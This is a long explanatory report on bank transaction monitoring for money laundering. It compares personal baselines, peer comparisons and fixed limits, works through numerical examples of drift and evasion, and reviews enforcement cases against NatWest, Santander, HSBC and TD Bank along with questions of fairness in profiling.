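### What vendors and banks claim

Companies often publish impressive figures. SAS's *Analytics comes to AML* (2012) claims that its software cut the number of items investigators had to handle at a large US bank by 46% and raised the "hit rate" of structuring alerts from 42% to 72%. RegTech Analyst's *SensaAI slashes false alerts in AML monitoring* repeats the software company SymphonyAI's claim that one bank cut its false positives by over 47%. HSBC cut its false positives by 20% with software from Ayasdi, according to Best Practice AI's *HSBC reduces false positives for money laundering detection by 20% using AI*.

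These are the companies' own claims, and the savings may well be real, but a percentage reduction is hard to interpret without knowing how many launderers the system missed. In the example of a million customers, a 47% cut would leave 10,589 honest customers flagged. If the bank found the same 500 launderers, 95.5% of alerts would still be false. If it found only 300, a large part of the saving would come from worse detection.

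The measures also differ, because SAS counts items of work and the other two count false positives. Redhead found that 2% to 10% of alerts become reports, far below SAS's starting hit rate of 42%. The difference may come from the bank, the scenario, or what SAS counted as a hit, since an investigation can be useful without leading to a report.

If such gains were common, industry-wide figures should have improved. EY (2018) surveyed banks in late 2017 and found that the share of alerts leading to reports had not risen since 2014. Redhead found only limited, anecdotal evidence that later reforms had reduced the number of low-value alerts. El Harras and Salahddine's 2025 review of 33 studies from 2020 to 2024, *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, still describes replacing traditional rules with machine learning as "more of an aspiration than a current reality".

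Banks also have reason to be careful about advertising fewer alerts. Redhead notes that FinCEN has penalised US banks for limiting alerts to the number their existing investigators could handle.

### What an investigator's decision can prove

All of these studies depend on knowing which alerts were correct. A customer can usually confirm fraud, but the launderer may be the only person who knows that money was laundered. As a specialist told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card". Researchers therefore usually count an alert as correct if it led to a filed report and as false if it was closed without one.

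A report does not prove a crime, and the authorities use few reports. According to Mitchell (2025), in *Europe's AML overhaul demands AI for effective compliance*, the Netherlands received 3.48 million reports in 2024 and identified less than 3.5% as suspicious. Dutch law asks firms to report unusual transactions and leaves the authorities to decide which are suspicious, which partly explains the low share. Redhead cites a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, that found about 10% of reports were likely to be of immediate value to investigators. An unused report may still be correct, because the police have limited staff and other priorities.

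Counting reports as successes also lets a bank improve its figures without detecting any more crime. In the first example, the bank has 20,480 alerts and reports the 500 launderers, for a false alert share of 97.6%. If its investigators became more cautious and also reported 1,500 honest customers, the apparent false alert share would fall to 90.2%. That is slightly lower than the share it would get from baselines that flagged three quarters fewer honest customers. Redhead found that banks under pressure from regulators do tend to report defensively.

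Protiviti (2023), a consultancy, advises banks to judge a system by how many warning signs it covers and whether auditors and regulators criticise it, as well as by its ratio of alerts to reports. This would discourage a bank from simply raising its thresholds, but neither of the additional measures shows how many launderers the system catches or misses. Many banks may not know their own error rates. In a Thomson Reuters survey described by Corporate Compliance Insights, 71% of participants did not know how many of their reports were false positives, and 78% did not know how many were false negatives.

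Another problem is that nobody has investigated the customers the system never flagged. Jullum and colleagues treated unflagged transactions as legitimate. Most of them surely were, but any laundering among them would have trained the model to treat such behaviour as normal.

In another US study, Zhang and Trubey trained models on the 6,113 alerts mentioned earlier. According to Jensen and Iosifidis, a bank must make two assumptions before it can use such a model on unflagged customers. The first is that, among customers who look the same in the data, those the old system flagged are no more likely to be launderers than those it did not flag. The second is that every kind of customer who might be a launderer had some chance of being flagged. The second assumption fails for launderers who always stay below every threshold, and these are the people a better system should find.

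The missing labels particularly bias tests against baselines. Suppose a bank tests a new baseline system on last year's records, and it flags the student who deposited $6,000. The old rule never flagged the student, so the records don't show whether the money was criminal. If the bank counts everyone it did not report as honest, the student becomes a false alert even if the money was criminal. A triage model avoids this problem because it only re-ranks alerts that somebody has already investigated. Past records will therefore tend to make triage models look better than baselines, regardless of which would find more crime. Randomly reviewing activity that did not trigger an alert would help, but a bank needs many such reviews to find even a few launderers.

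### The missing comparison

No study described here or in Jensen and Iosifidis's review compares a uniform limit with a personal baseline on the same laundering data. The closest evidence is indirect and mixed.

Redhead argues that banks have made their task harder by looking for patterns of crime instead of departures from a customer's known behaviour. A bank knows its customers fairly well, but can only guess what laundering looks like. He also found that 50% to 60% of the cases that staff refer become reports, a far higher share than for automated alerts. This may be partly because staff who deal with a customer have a rough sense of what is normal for that customer. But they also rule out innocent explanations before they refer a case, which an automated baseline does not do.

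However, Savage and colleagues expect systems that learn from past cases to be more precise than systems that look for unusual behaviour, because unusual behaviour is often not laundering. But systems that learn from past cases can only find behaviour similar to what investigators have seen before. Fruth, in his Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence column, argues that software for finding anomalies catches mistakes that professional launderers are unlikely to make. His firm advises banks on money laundering, and he was recommending a different approach.

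Jensen and Iosifidis describe a test in which Lorenz and colleagues tried seven ways of finding unusual bitcoin transactions without labels. All seven did substantially worse than a model trained on labelled examples. This is evidence against relying on unusualness alone, although bitcoin payments may differ from bank payments and none of the seven methods used customer-specific baselines. Tertychnyi and colleagues studied about 330,000 bank clients from three countries and found that their model did worse when they trained it separately for each country. This suggests that a more specific system can lose more accuracy from having less training data than it gains from being specific.

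A fair comparison would be simple to design. A bank would run both systems on the same customers over the same months, with each threshold set to produce, say, 5,000 alerts. Investigators would review all the alerts without knowing which system had raised each one, along with a random sample of customers whom neither had flagged. The difference would be obvious if it were as large as in the first example, where the uniform rule with a higher threshold finds 200 launderers in about 5,200 alerts and the baselines find 500 in about 5,500. If each review cost €50, as in the earlier tuning example, reviewing both sets of alerts would cost at most €500,000, and less if the systems flagged some of the same people.

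## What happens when a customer changes or the baseline goes stale?

A bank that compares a customer's transactions with an expected amount has to keep that amount up to date. Businesses grow, prices rise and people change jobs, so a figure that suited a customer when the account opened may be wrong two years later. Statisticians call this drift. The bank usually corrects for it by using the customer's recent transactions, but it shouldn't trust those transactions if the customer is laundering money.

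### An honest café, a lockdown and a launderer

Suppose a café deposits €10,000 in cash every month, then rents the premises next door and its deposits double. The change is legitimate and affects one customer, so the bank should ask the café about it once and raise the expected amount.

In spring 2020 the pandemic changed many customers' behaviour at once. Governments closed cafés and shops, and in Britain cash machine withdrawals roughly halved within weeks. Suppose the café's deposits fall to €1,000 a month for three months and then return to €10,000, and the bank flags any month that exceeds 1.5 times the mean of the previous six. When the café reopens, that mean is €5,500 and the ratio is 1.8. The mean stays at €5,500 for another three months, until the closed months begin to drop out, so the café triggers an alert in each of its first four months back. If the bank has 1,700 such cafés,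 as in the tuning example, it gets 6,800 alerts about cafés that have only reopened, compared with 408 in a whole year from its scenario for large cash deposits.

The same rule misses a café that kept depositing €10,000 a month while it was closed, because its ratio is exactly 1. A comparison with other cafés would reveal it, as it did with the seaside café whose deposits did not rise in summer.

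The third kind of change is deliberate. A café owner might mix a little criminal cash with the takings and add slightly more each month, so that the bank comes to treat the larger amounts as normal. The deposits can be identical to those of an honest café that is becoming popular. The bank can only tell the two apart with evidence from outside the account, such as a lease, tax returns or suppliers' invoices.

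### How quickly should a baseline move?

A fixed baseline stays at the figure the bank recorded when the account was opened or last reviewed. The customer's later deposits cannot affect it, but it slowly goes out of date. A business that grows legitimately by 10% a year will deposit more than three times its opening figure after 12 years.

A moving window, such as the mean of the last six months, follows the customer automatically. An exponentially weighted baseline also does this, but it gives recent months more weight and never drops a month altogether. Each month the bank calculates:

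new baseline = λ × this month's amount + (1 − λ) × old baseline

The bank chooses λ (lambda), a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.25, the old baseline is €10,000 and the café deposits €14,000, the new baseline is €11,000. The latest month counts for 25% of the baseline, the one before it for about 19%, and the one before that for about 14%. The bank needs to store only one number per customer, which is convenient if it has millions of them.

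The two methods treat a single large deposit differently. If the café deposits €40,000 one month because the owner sold a van, a six-month window raises the baseline to €15,000 for six months and then drops it back to €10,000. The weighted baseline rises to €17,500 straight away and declines gradually, to about €11,800 by the sixth month.

A short window or a high λ lets the bank adapt quickly to an honest change, but it also lets a dishonest customer move the baseline quickly.

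### The account that never triggers an alert

Suppose the café has deposited €10,000 a month for six months, and the owner then increases the deposits by 10% every month. The bank still flags any month above 1.5 times the mean of the previous six.

If this month's deposit is x, last month's was x ÷ 1.1, the month before that was x ÷ 1.1², and so on. The six previous deposits add up to 4.355x, so their mean is about 0.726x. The ratio is therefore:

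x ÷ 0.726x ≈ 1.38

The ratio starts at 1.1 in the first month of growth, reaches 1.38 in the sixth and then stays there, however large the deposits become, so the alert never fires. After two years the café deposits about €98,500 a month, or 9.8 times the original amount. Its deposits over the two years total about €973,000, compared with €240,000 if they had stayed at the original level.

An exponentially weighted baseline has the same weakness. If deposits grow by a share g each month, the ratio settles at 1 + g ÷ λ, which is 1.4 for 10% growth and a λ of 0.25. Using a median instead of a mean does not help either. The median protected the earlier café's baseline from a single van sale, but steady growth raises every month's deposits, and at 10% growth the ratio to the median settles at 1.39.

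A launderer who knew the rule could grow deposits faster than 10% without triggering the alert. For three window lengths, the table shows the fastest steady growth that never triggers the alert and how many alerts an honest café would trigger if its deposits doubled once and stayed at that level.

| Window | Fastest growth without an alert | Size after two years | Alerts after an honest doubling |
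|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 23.3% a month | About 150 times | 1 |
| 6 months | 12.9% a month | About 18 times | 2 |
| 12 months | 6.8% a month | About 5 times | 4 |

A longer window allows less hidden growth but produces more alerts about honest customers. Even with a 12-month window, a patient launderer could multiply the deposits by five in two years. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.3 would catch the 10% growth, but it would also flag many cafés that merely had a good month.

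### Adding a check the customer cannot move

The bank can keep the moving window and add a second alert for any month above three times the amount expected at opening. With an expected amount of €10,000, this alert fires in month 12 of the growth, when the café deposits about €31,400. By then the café has deposited about €115,000 more than it would have at a steady €10,000 a month. Without the second alert, the excess would reach about €733,000 after two years.

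Comparing the café with its peers also works. If other cafés deposit an average of €12,000 with a standard deviation of €4,000, a score above +3 means a deposit of more than €24,000, which the café reaches in month 10. The peer baseline has the advantage of rising with inflation and falling in a lockdown.

A third option is to limit how fast the baseline may rise, for instance by no more than 3% a month unless an investigator approves a larger increase. The growing café then triggers an alert in month 6. A launderer who knew about this limit could still raise the deposits slowly, but only to about three times the original amount in two years.

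Each check responds differently to the three kinds of change. The next table shows how, assuming nobody at the bank resets a baseline after an alert.

| Check | Deposits double and stay there | All cafés close for three months, then reopen | Deposits grow 10% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1.5 times the mean of the last six months | 2 alerts | 4 alerts | Never fires |
| The same, with the baseline rising at most 3% a month | 10 alerts | 10 alerts | Fires in month 6 |
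| Above three times the opening figure | None | None | Fires in month 12 |
| More than 3 standard deviations above other cafés | None | None | Fires in month 10 |

The limit on the baseline's rise catches the growth earliest but produces the most alerts about honest cafés. After an honest doubling, an investigator could end those alerts by checking the new lease and raising the baseline. After a lockdown, though, the bank would have to reset every café's baseline at once, probably without reviewing them individually. The opening figure and the peer comparison cause fewer false alerts but would miss a café that doubled its deposits with criminal money and stopped there. A bank that combines the moving window with either of them would at least see the doubling and the slow growth.

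The opening figure helps only if the bank keeps it on file. If the bank overwrites it whenever the customer exceeds it, as bunq did with the flower trader, the fixed baseline becomes a moving one. Changes to expected-activity profiles should generally need senior approval, and the approver needs to see the original figure, the previous changes and the evidence for each. Banks can largely decide for themselves how often to review the figure. FinCEN, for example, requires US banks to update customer information "on a risk basis" rather than by a fixed date.

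### Research on contaminated detectors

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied the same problem in a network attack detector that regularly relearned what normal traffic looked like. An attacker could hide a future attack by adding useless traffic beforehand, so that the detector came to accept large fluctuations as normal. In the gradual version, named after the boiling frog story, the attacker added a little more each week. The researchers reduced the damage by replacing the detector's usual statistics with more robust ones related to the median. This works when most of the data is legitimate, so it would help a bank less if the customer controls the whole transaction history.

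Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move a detector that accepts anything close enough to the average of past data. The distance depends on whether the detector discards old data. Suppose a bank accepts any payment within €1,000 of a customer's average and has 100 past payments on record. The customer makes 1,000 more, each exactly €1,000 above the current average. If the bank averages all the payments, each new one has less effect than the last, and the average rises by about €2,400. If it averages only the latest 100, the original 100 soon drop out and the average rises by about €19,500.

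They also showed that an attacker who supplies only a limited share of the data can move the average only by a limited amount. This is a good argument for peer comparisons. A café owner supplies all the data in the café's own history, but only one part in 1,700 of the data for all the bank's cafés. The protection is much weaker in a small group, particularly if the same gang owns several of its members.

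Neither study used bank data. A launderer also knows less than the attackers in these models, because banks do not publish their thresholds. Someone willing to lose a few accounts could still find them by trial and error. The cases below suggest that launderers have often not needed to be so careful.

### NatWest and the gold dealer

Fowler Oldfield, a company in Bradford that bought and sold gold, opened an account with the British bank NatWest in November 2011. The bank's relationship manager recorded that the company expected sales of £15 million a year, that buyers would pay by electronic transfer, and that the bank would handle no cash for it. In its five years as a customer, the company deposited about £365 million, including about £264 million in cash. These figures come from the *Agreed Statement of Facts* that NatWest accepted when it pleaded guilty in a prosecution brought by the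 Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms.

For the first two years the account mostly received transfers and paid out cash, with which the company bought gold. According to the statement, nobody can tell whether "no cash" was meant to cover these withdrawals. In November 2013 the flow reversed, with cash coming in and transfers going out. The company had deposited a little over £170,000 in cash in the previous 22 months. It deposited £148,760 in November alone, £1.2 million in February 2014 and £2.4 million in June. The bank's own barrister called the change "startling", according to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021).

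Between December and June the cash deposits grew by about 35% a month, much faster than the slow growth in the café example. The simple rule of 1.5 times the previous six months' mean would have flagged every one of those months.

A check on total turnover would have been slower than a check for cash deposits. A limit of three times the opening forecast would have been £45 million a year, and an investigator noted annual turnover of about £51 million only in April 2015. The valuable part of the original expectation was the kind of transaction, because a customer that is not supposed to deposit cash stands out as soon as it does so.

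NatWest's monitoring software compared accounts with their own history and with their peers, through a rule that staff called the "Security Blanket". The rule first flagged Fowler Oldfield in August 2015, 21 months after the cash began to arrive. NatWest had not tuned it since introducing it in 2008. In March 2015 an internal review found a "high probability" that the rule was not working as intended, but advised against retuning it completely because the task was too complex and the bank had no full-sized test system.

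The data was also wrong because the software recorded cash that couriers took directly to the bank's cash centres as cheques, which it treated as less risky. At least £165 million of Fowler Oldfield's cash was recorded this way. An investigator noticed the error in October 2014 but does not seem to have reported it to anyone who could correct it. The bank fixed it only in March 2017, at a cost of about £8,500.

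NatWest had other rules specifically for cash, and one of them flagged the account in March and May 2014. In June 2014 the bank switched those rules off for customers of this type, and over the next 15 months the company deposited more than £90 million in cash. The bank introduced new rules in late 2015, but its system allowed staff to process only about 6,500 alerts a month when 9,000 were arriving. So in January 2016 it switched off rules that had led to few or no suspicious activity reports. Nobody knows whether the bank considered that poor investigations might explain why there were so few reports.

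The investigators received 10 alerts from the software and 11 internal reports from the bank's staff, some about strong-smelling cash and large numbers of Scottish banknotes arriving in England. At the Walsall branch, people brought in so much cash in bin liners that the bags sometimes broke. But until February 2015 the investigators could not open the database that held customers' expected activity. They usually asked the relationship manager or relied on what he had told others, and he assured them that the cash was normal for the business. The bank dismissed him for other misconduct on the account, but its internal investigation found no evidence that he knew of any crime.

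The investigators also moved the baseline themselves. One closed the May 2014 alert because there had been "no change in activity from previous investigation". According to a later internal review, the bank's procedure required them to consider only what had happened since the last closed alert. Each closed alert thus became the standard for the next one, and cash activity that would have been highly unusual in 2013 was treated as a continuation in 2015. Even after the investigators gained access to the database, their notes do not show that any of them compared the account with the company's expected activity.

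As a high-risk customer, Fowler Oldfield should have had a full review every year, but it never had one. In December 2013, a month after the cash deposits started, a bulk exercise to correct customers' industry codes apparently lowered the company's rating from high risk to low. The relationship manager raised the expected turnover on file to £30 million in October 2013, and to about £100 million, 90% of it in cash, in March 2016. The reviewer who handled the second update does not seem to have looked at the transactions.

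NatWest's original expectation was therefore good enough to expose the change, but the bank did not use it. When it finally updated the figure, it simply recorded the customer's existing activity. NatWest was the first bank convicted under Britain's 2007 money laundering regulations. It had to pay a £264.8 million fine, a £460,000 confiscation order and the FCA's costs, according to *NatWest fined following guilty pleas* (2021), a summary by the law firm Willkie.

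### Santander UK and the translation business

In May 2013 a company opened an account with Santander UK, saying it provided translation services and expected about £5,000 a month. It was actually a money service business, which moves money for its own customers. About £269 million had passed through the account by the time the bank closed it, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), which fined Santander £107.8 million for failures between 2012 and 2017.

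Large payments began in October 2013. In November the monitoring system produced an alert because transactions had exceeded £1.5 million in a month, or 300 times the declared figure. A rule set at three times the declared figure would have produced an alert at £15,000, but the software could not apply such a rule because it did not take a business customer's expected turnover into account. Santander placed the company in a division for businesses with an expected turnover below £250,000 a year. Even a uniform limit for that division could have been far lower, since the monthly limit of £1.5 million was six times the division's annual maximum.

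No investigator reviewed the alert until March 2014, by which time about £26 million had passed through the account. The investigator saw that the company had misrepresented its business, suspected that the money came from crime and recommended closing the account, but nobody closed it. A second investigator reached the same conclusion in September 2014, when more than £86 million had passed through, and the account again stayed open. In February 2015 a third investigator thought the payments were consistent with a legitimate money service business, but still recommended closure because Santander did not want such customers.

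In September 2015 the bank finally moved to close the account, but a law enforcement agency asked it to keep the account open. Santander agreed, as it was entitled to, but then failed to check whether the agency still wanted it open. According to the FCA, the account stayed open until the regulator wrote to the bank in December 2016.

The declared baseline of £5,000 was false but, like the flower trader's list of suppliers, it could have exposed the customer if the bank had compared it with the account. The bank's failure was that its software never used the figure. The bank's investigators discovered the truth, but until 2016 the bank had no process for using their findings to change a customer's risk rating or monitoring.

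The case also shows the limits of better alerts. An October alert from a £15,000 threshold would have gained the bank very little if it had also waited four months for an investigator and another 18 months for anyone to act on the recommendation.

### HSBC and TD Bank

In December 2021 the FCA fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in its British transaction monitoring between 2010 and 2018. The problems concerned the bank's scenarios and thresholds more than its expectations for individual customers. Until 2014, HSBC had not properly considered whether its scenarios covered the signs of money laundering it needed to look for. It also failed to adequately test and update the thresholds, or to check that the data entering the system was complete and accurate. Even an up-to-date customer baseline can be useless if the threshold applied to it is years old, so HSBC's case, like NatWest's untuned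 rule, was a failure to update.

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, made few changes to its monitoring scenarios between 2014 and 2022, even as it added new products and its staff warned of gaps. According to the Justice Department, the bank left about $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, or 92% of its total volume. These included domestic transfers between banks and most cheques. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to US charges that included conspiring to launder money, and it and its parent agreed to pay about $3 billion to the Justice Department and several regulators.

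For the unmonitored payments, it made no difference whether TD's expectations of a customer were wrong or out of date, because the software had nothing to compare them with. Cash was harder to overlook, but one money laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank, largely in big cash deposits, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep the deposits going through.

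## When is a uniform limit the better tool?

NatWest, bunq and Santander each had a useful expectation on file for at least one customer, but staff ignored it, replaced it or used software that could not read it. A uniform limit avoids these problems, since nobody has to forecast a figure for each customer or keep it up to date. But it inconveniences honest customers who need to exceed it, and it leaves criminals free to operate just below it.

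### What a fixed limit does well

Contactless cards show the advantages of a uniform limit. A shopper taps the card without entering a PIN, so a tap does not confirm that the shopper owns the card. Until March 2026, British rules allowed at most £100 per tap. A bank also had to ask for authentication, usually the PIN, after £300 of contactless spending or five taps in a row, according to the FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025).

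A thief could therefore spend at most £300 with a card from a bank that limited total spending between PIN entries, and £500 with one from a bank that limited the number of taps, or less if the owner had used the card since last entering the PIN. The bank knew this maximum before it issued the card, and it was the same for new customers. A personal baseline offers no such guarantee, because a thief who buys £60 of groceries at the owner's usual supermarket fits the owner's habits.

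A cap also makes the bank decide before the money leaves. At Santander, about £26 million passed through the translation company's account before anyone reviewed the first alert. If the bank had capped accounts in that division at £250,000 a year, the turnover the division was meant for, further payments would have stopped until somebody agreed to lift the cap, though that person might have agreed too easily, as bunq's analyst did. Stopping payments first matters even more for instant transfers, which must arrive within ten seconds in the EU.

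Fixed limits are also easy to check. An auditor can test a £100 cap by searching for any tap above £100, but needs the customer's history, the formula and every change that staff made to test a personal baseline. The FCA notes that limits are "easily understood by customers", who can tell in advance whether a payment will go through.

Customers also cannot shift a fixed limit by gradually changing their behavior, so the café that increased its deposits by 10% a month could not have stayed under one indefinitely. And an analyst cannot change a limit set by law, even if a customer's story is convincing.

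A well-known limit can help investigators detect people who try to avoid it. Many law enforcement officials interviewed for the US Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) said that the requirement to report cash transactions over $10,000 pushes criminals into behaviour that is easier to detect, such as structuring. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. Homeland Security investigators said that a higher limit could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the limit.

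### The burden on honest customers

Financial institutions filed 20.9 million cash reports in fiscal year 2023, 62% more than in 2002. One likely reason is that the Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The limit would be about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, and GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted limit would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. A uniform limit can therefore become outdated, as a baseline can, but for every customer at once. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that no published data shows $10,000 to be the right figure for catching criminals, and that the Supreme Court accepted it in the 1970s because it was then "abnormally large".

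In 2023, investigators accessed fewer than 3% of the 167 million of these reports filed since 2014. The rest still have value because agencies search the reports like a database and cannot know in advance which ones they will need. An estimated 91% of agencies called the reports important to investigations or prosecutions, and 76% thought a higher limit would hurt their work. But about 90% also said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, though some would have worked less efficiently.

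The burden falls mainly on customers like the shop in the earlier example. Among reports that gave an industry, food shops, restaurants and petrol stations were the most common, and investigators opened only 1.5% to 1.8% of the reports on them, compared with 2.3% of all reports. GAO calculated from FinCEN's estimates that a report costs about $3.40 to file, which would total $71 million for the 2023 reports. Some banks and credit unions put the cost at $10 to $81 per report, and at $10 the total would be $209 million.

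The limit also allows a shop to deposit $9,500 on each of 25 trading days, or $237,500 a month, without triggering a cash report, though the bank should still notice the pattern. Bank representatives say some customers cancel or split a large transaction because they are uncomfortable giving their personal details. Splitting it to avoid the report may be a crime, and the bank then has to report the customer as suspicious. Some of the 900,000 instances of structuring may therefore come from people who only wanted to keep their details private.

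### Exempting established businesses

In 1994, Congress required the Treasury to create exemptions to address the problem of routine reports on honest businesses. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank can exempt other banks, government bodies, and companies listed on the main stock exchanges based on the type of organization they are, and an ordinary business based on how it uses its account.

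An ordinary business qualifies for an exemption if it has held an account for two months and has made five or more reportable cash transactions within a year. A bank can exempt a newer customer if it documents a risk assessment and reasonably believes that the business has a legitimate need for frequent cash transactions. The business must not earn more than half its gross revenue from certain activities, including selling cars, gambling, pawnbroking and practising law. The bank must review the exemption every year and still report anything suspicious.

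These conditions make the exemption a customer-specific exception to a uniform rule. The bank uses its knowledge of the customer's business and of the account's "actual or anticipated activity" to decide that the ordinary limit serves no purpose. Suppose a supermarket deposits $15,000 in cash on 300 days a year. After five reports, the bank can file one form instead of the other 295 reports that year.

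Banks rarely use these exemptions. Large and regional banks told GAO that exemptions take more time, cost more and carry more compliance risk than filing the reports. At $3.40 a report, exempting the supermarket saves about $1,000 a year, but exempting a shop with 20 reportable deposits a year saves only $68, which may not cover the cost of the annual review. Smaller banks said that many of their customers did not qualify. A grocery shop that also sells lottery tickets and money transfers may well qualify, but the bank has to work out what share of the shop's revenue comes from those sales.

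The exemption for listed companies is simpler but covers only about 6,000 firms, while nearly 11 million business customers appeared in the 2023 reports. Officials from the tax authority's criminal investigation division, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations supported exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants. Their agencies would then receive fewer reports, so their support is good evidence that many reports are of little use to them.

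### Limits that honest customers can get past

A low limit inconveniences honest customers little if they have another way to pay. From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will forbid businesses to accept more than €10,000 in cash for goods or services, whether in one payment or several linked ones. Member states can set lower limits. The ban will not cover sales between private individuals or deposits at a bank, although banks will have to report deposits above the limit.

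A shop can therefore continue to deposit its takings, but a dealer cannot accept €12,000 in notes for a car, even from a customer of 20 years. Most buyers can pay by bank transfer. The ceiling is harder on people without a bank account and on those who value the privacy of cash. A buyer with criminal cash has to put it into an account first, and banks look for criminal cash in deposits.

The contactless cap works in a similar way. A customer who wants to spend £150 can still do so by inserting the card and entering the PIN, which a thief probably does not know.

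The UK has nevertheless stopped setting this cap. The limit was £10 when contactless cards appeared in 2007 and rose in steps to £100 in 2021, according to Computer Weekly's *Contactless payment limit removal will happen overnight, but change won’t*. Since 19 March 2026, a payment firm has been able to accept a contactless payment of any amount without authentication if it reasonably judges the risk to be low. The firm can set its own limits, and the FCA suggests also considering the customer's normal spending pattern and location. The firm must still refund customers for unauthorised payments in most cases, so it has a financial reason to be careful.

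Of the 155 members of the public who responded to the FCA's consultation, 84% opposed the change. They chose to respond, so they may not represent the public, and many assumed that banks would raise their limits. City AM's *Banks keep £100 contactless limit despite new powers* reports that the largest banks (Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest and Santander) all kept the £100 cap, citing low demand. They were free to use customer-specific limits but kept the same one, at least for the time being. The average contactless payment is about £18, so few customers would notice a higher cap. Payment firms had also warned that shops and customers would find it confusing if every bank had a different limit.

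Customers can also set their own limits. LBC's *Contactless card limit rule changes come into force from Thursday* reports that many British banks let customers choose a contactless limit below £100, and the FCA now says that firms should consider offering this. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation (2024) requires banks to let customers set a maximum for instant transfers on request, per day or per payment, and to refuse any order that exceeds it.

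Customers set these limits themselves, so the limits are specific to each customer without any profiling. They protect against theft but not money laundering, because a launderer would choose a high limit. They protect less well against a fraudster who persuades the customer to make the payment, because the EU rule lets customers change their limit at any time before they place an order, and the fraudster can persuade them to raise it first.

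The British payments industry told the FCA that fewer than 1% of customers who can change their contactless limit do so. The bank's default therefore matters far more than the option to change it.

### Is it fair to profile customers?

A bank that compares customers with similar people has to decide who is similar. The Dutch Banking Association suggests grouping individuals by age and place of residence, among other things. Both criteria can be reasonable, but where people live often reflects their income and origin. If a bank expects only small transactions from people in a poor district, it will question them about sums that it would ignore elsewhere.

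The Dutch tax authority used applicants' nationality to help select childcare benefit claims for extra checks, and in 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing. The case did not involve a bank, but banks also use personal data to sort people by risk, so Dutch readers have particular reason to worry about this practice.

In the United States, the questions may become more intrusive. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to state explicitly that banks may ask people who own or control a business customer about their immigration status and permission to work, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*. The proposal would not require banks to ask in every case. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) warns that banks may struggle to decide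 how to detect and respond to owners who may not work lawfully in the country. FinCEN is accepting comments on the proposal until 19 January 2027. A bank that asks only owners with foreign names would treat equally honest customers differently.

Customers may also find a decision based on a profile hard to contest. When a £150 tap fails, the customer can learn the reason and enter a PIN. But if a bank blocks an account because of a score of +4 against 200 other customers, the customer cannot see the group, the other customers' data or the formula. If the bank has filed a suspicious activity report, it must not reveal that. bunq accepted the explanation of the girl whose account it had blocked, but later ended the relationship.

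However, uniform limits can be unfair too. Suppose a bank has 100,000 honest customers, of whom 10,000 have close family abroad. It flags anyone who sends more than €1,000 abroad in a month:

| Honest customers | Number | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With close family abroad | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| Others | 90,000 | 900 | 1% |

The rule is the same for everyone, but customers with family abroad are eight times as likely to be flagged. They make up 10% of customers and account for 47% of false alerts. A personal baseline would remove most of this difference, because a transfer of €1,200 home every month would match the customer's own history. The Dutch Banking Association illustrates the same benefit for a group profile with the example of a client who regularly supports relatives abroad.

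Limits can also vary by place. The $1,000 reporting limit for money services businesses near the Mexican border applies only in certain ZIP codes, as Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) explains. The limit was $200 in an earlier version of the order, and FinCEN raised it to reduce the "burden on legitimate businesses", according to *FinCEN Expands Southwest Border GTO, Raises Reporting Threshold*. A person who changes $1,500 in cash may therefore appear in a federal database because of where the shop is. Ordinary cash reports also raise privacy concerns. Three banks told GAO that they collect the details of people making deposits well under $10,000, in case the day's total passes that amount.

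A bank can make profiling less unfair by using only variables that change what an account should normally look like. Age can be one, as in the case of the girl's account at bunq, and so can a café's location if its trade is seasonal. A private customer's postcode or nationality is a much weaker guide to how much money should pass through the account, so a bank should have a good reason for using either. Leaving them out doesn't remove all the unfairness, since other facts, such as the countries a customer sends money to, can act as proxies for them.

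The bank should therefore also calculate the false positive rate for each group, as in the table above. This is difficult if the bank does not know customers' ethnic origin, which European data protection law restricts it from recording. It might have to use nationality or birthplace as an imperfect substitute. The rate also depends on investigators' decisions. If they are quicker to report customers with foreign names, the bank will count more of their alerts as correct, and the group's false positive rate will look lower than it is. Asking a second investigator to review a sample of cases with the names removed would help reveal this bias.

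If the rates differ, the bank could set a higher threshold for customers with family abroad. That would reduce false alerts, but it would also make the group attractive to launderers, and treating people differently because of their background might be unlawful. Comparing each customer with their own past transfers seems better, as long as the bank also has a check that customers cannot shift by gradually changing their behaviour. The bank can make its decisions easier to contest by telling customers which payment it is asking about and what evidence would settle the question, without saying whether it has filed a report.

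### Combining a cap, a peer threshold and a baseline

Fixed limits and personal baselines fail in different ways, so a bank can use one to cover the other's failures. The FCA's contactless guidance allows a firm to set an overall limit, let customers choose a lower one, and check each tap against the customer's usual spending.

The same idea could apply to cash. Suppose a bank has three rules for its cafés:

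- **Cap:** the bank accepts at most €100,000 in cash a month from any café, unless the café provides evidence that it needs more.
- **Peer alert:** the bank flags any café that deposits more than €24,000 a month, which is three standard deviations above the average in the earlier example.
- **Personal alert:** the bank flags any month above 1.5 times the café's own average for the previous six months.

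| What happens | Cap | Peer alert | Personal alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new café tries to deposit €500,000 in its first month | Blocks €400,000 | Fires | No history to use |
| A café's deposits jump from €10,000 to €20,000 a month | No effect | Does not fire | Fires |
| A café's deposits grow from €10,000 by 10% a month | Blocks the excess from month 25 | Fires from month 10 | Never fires |
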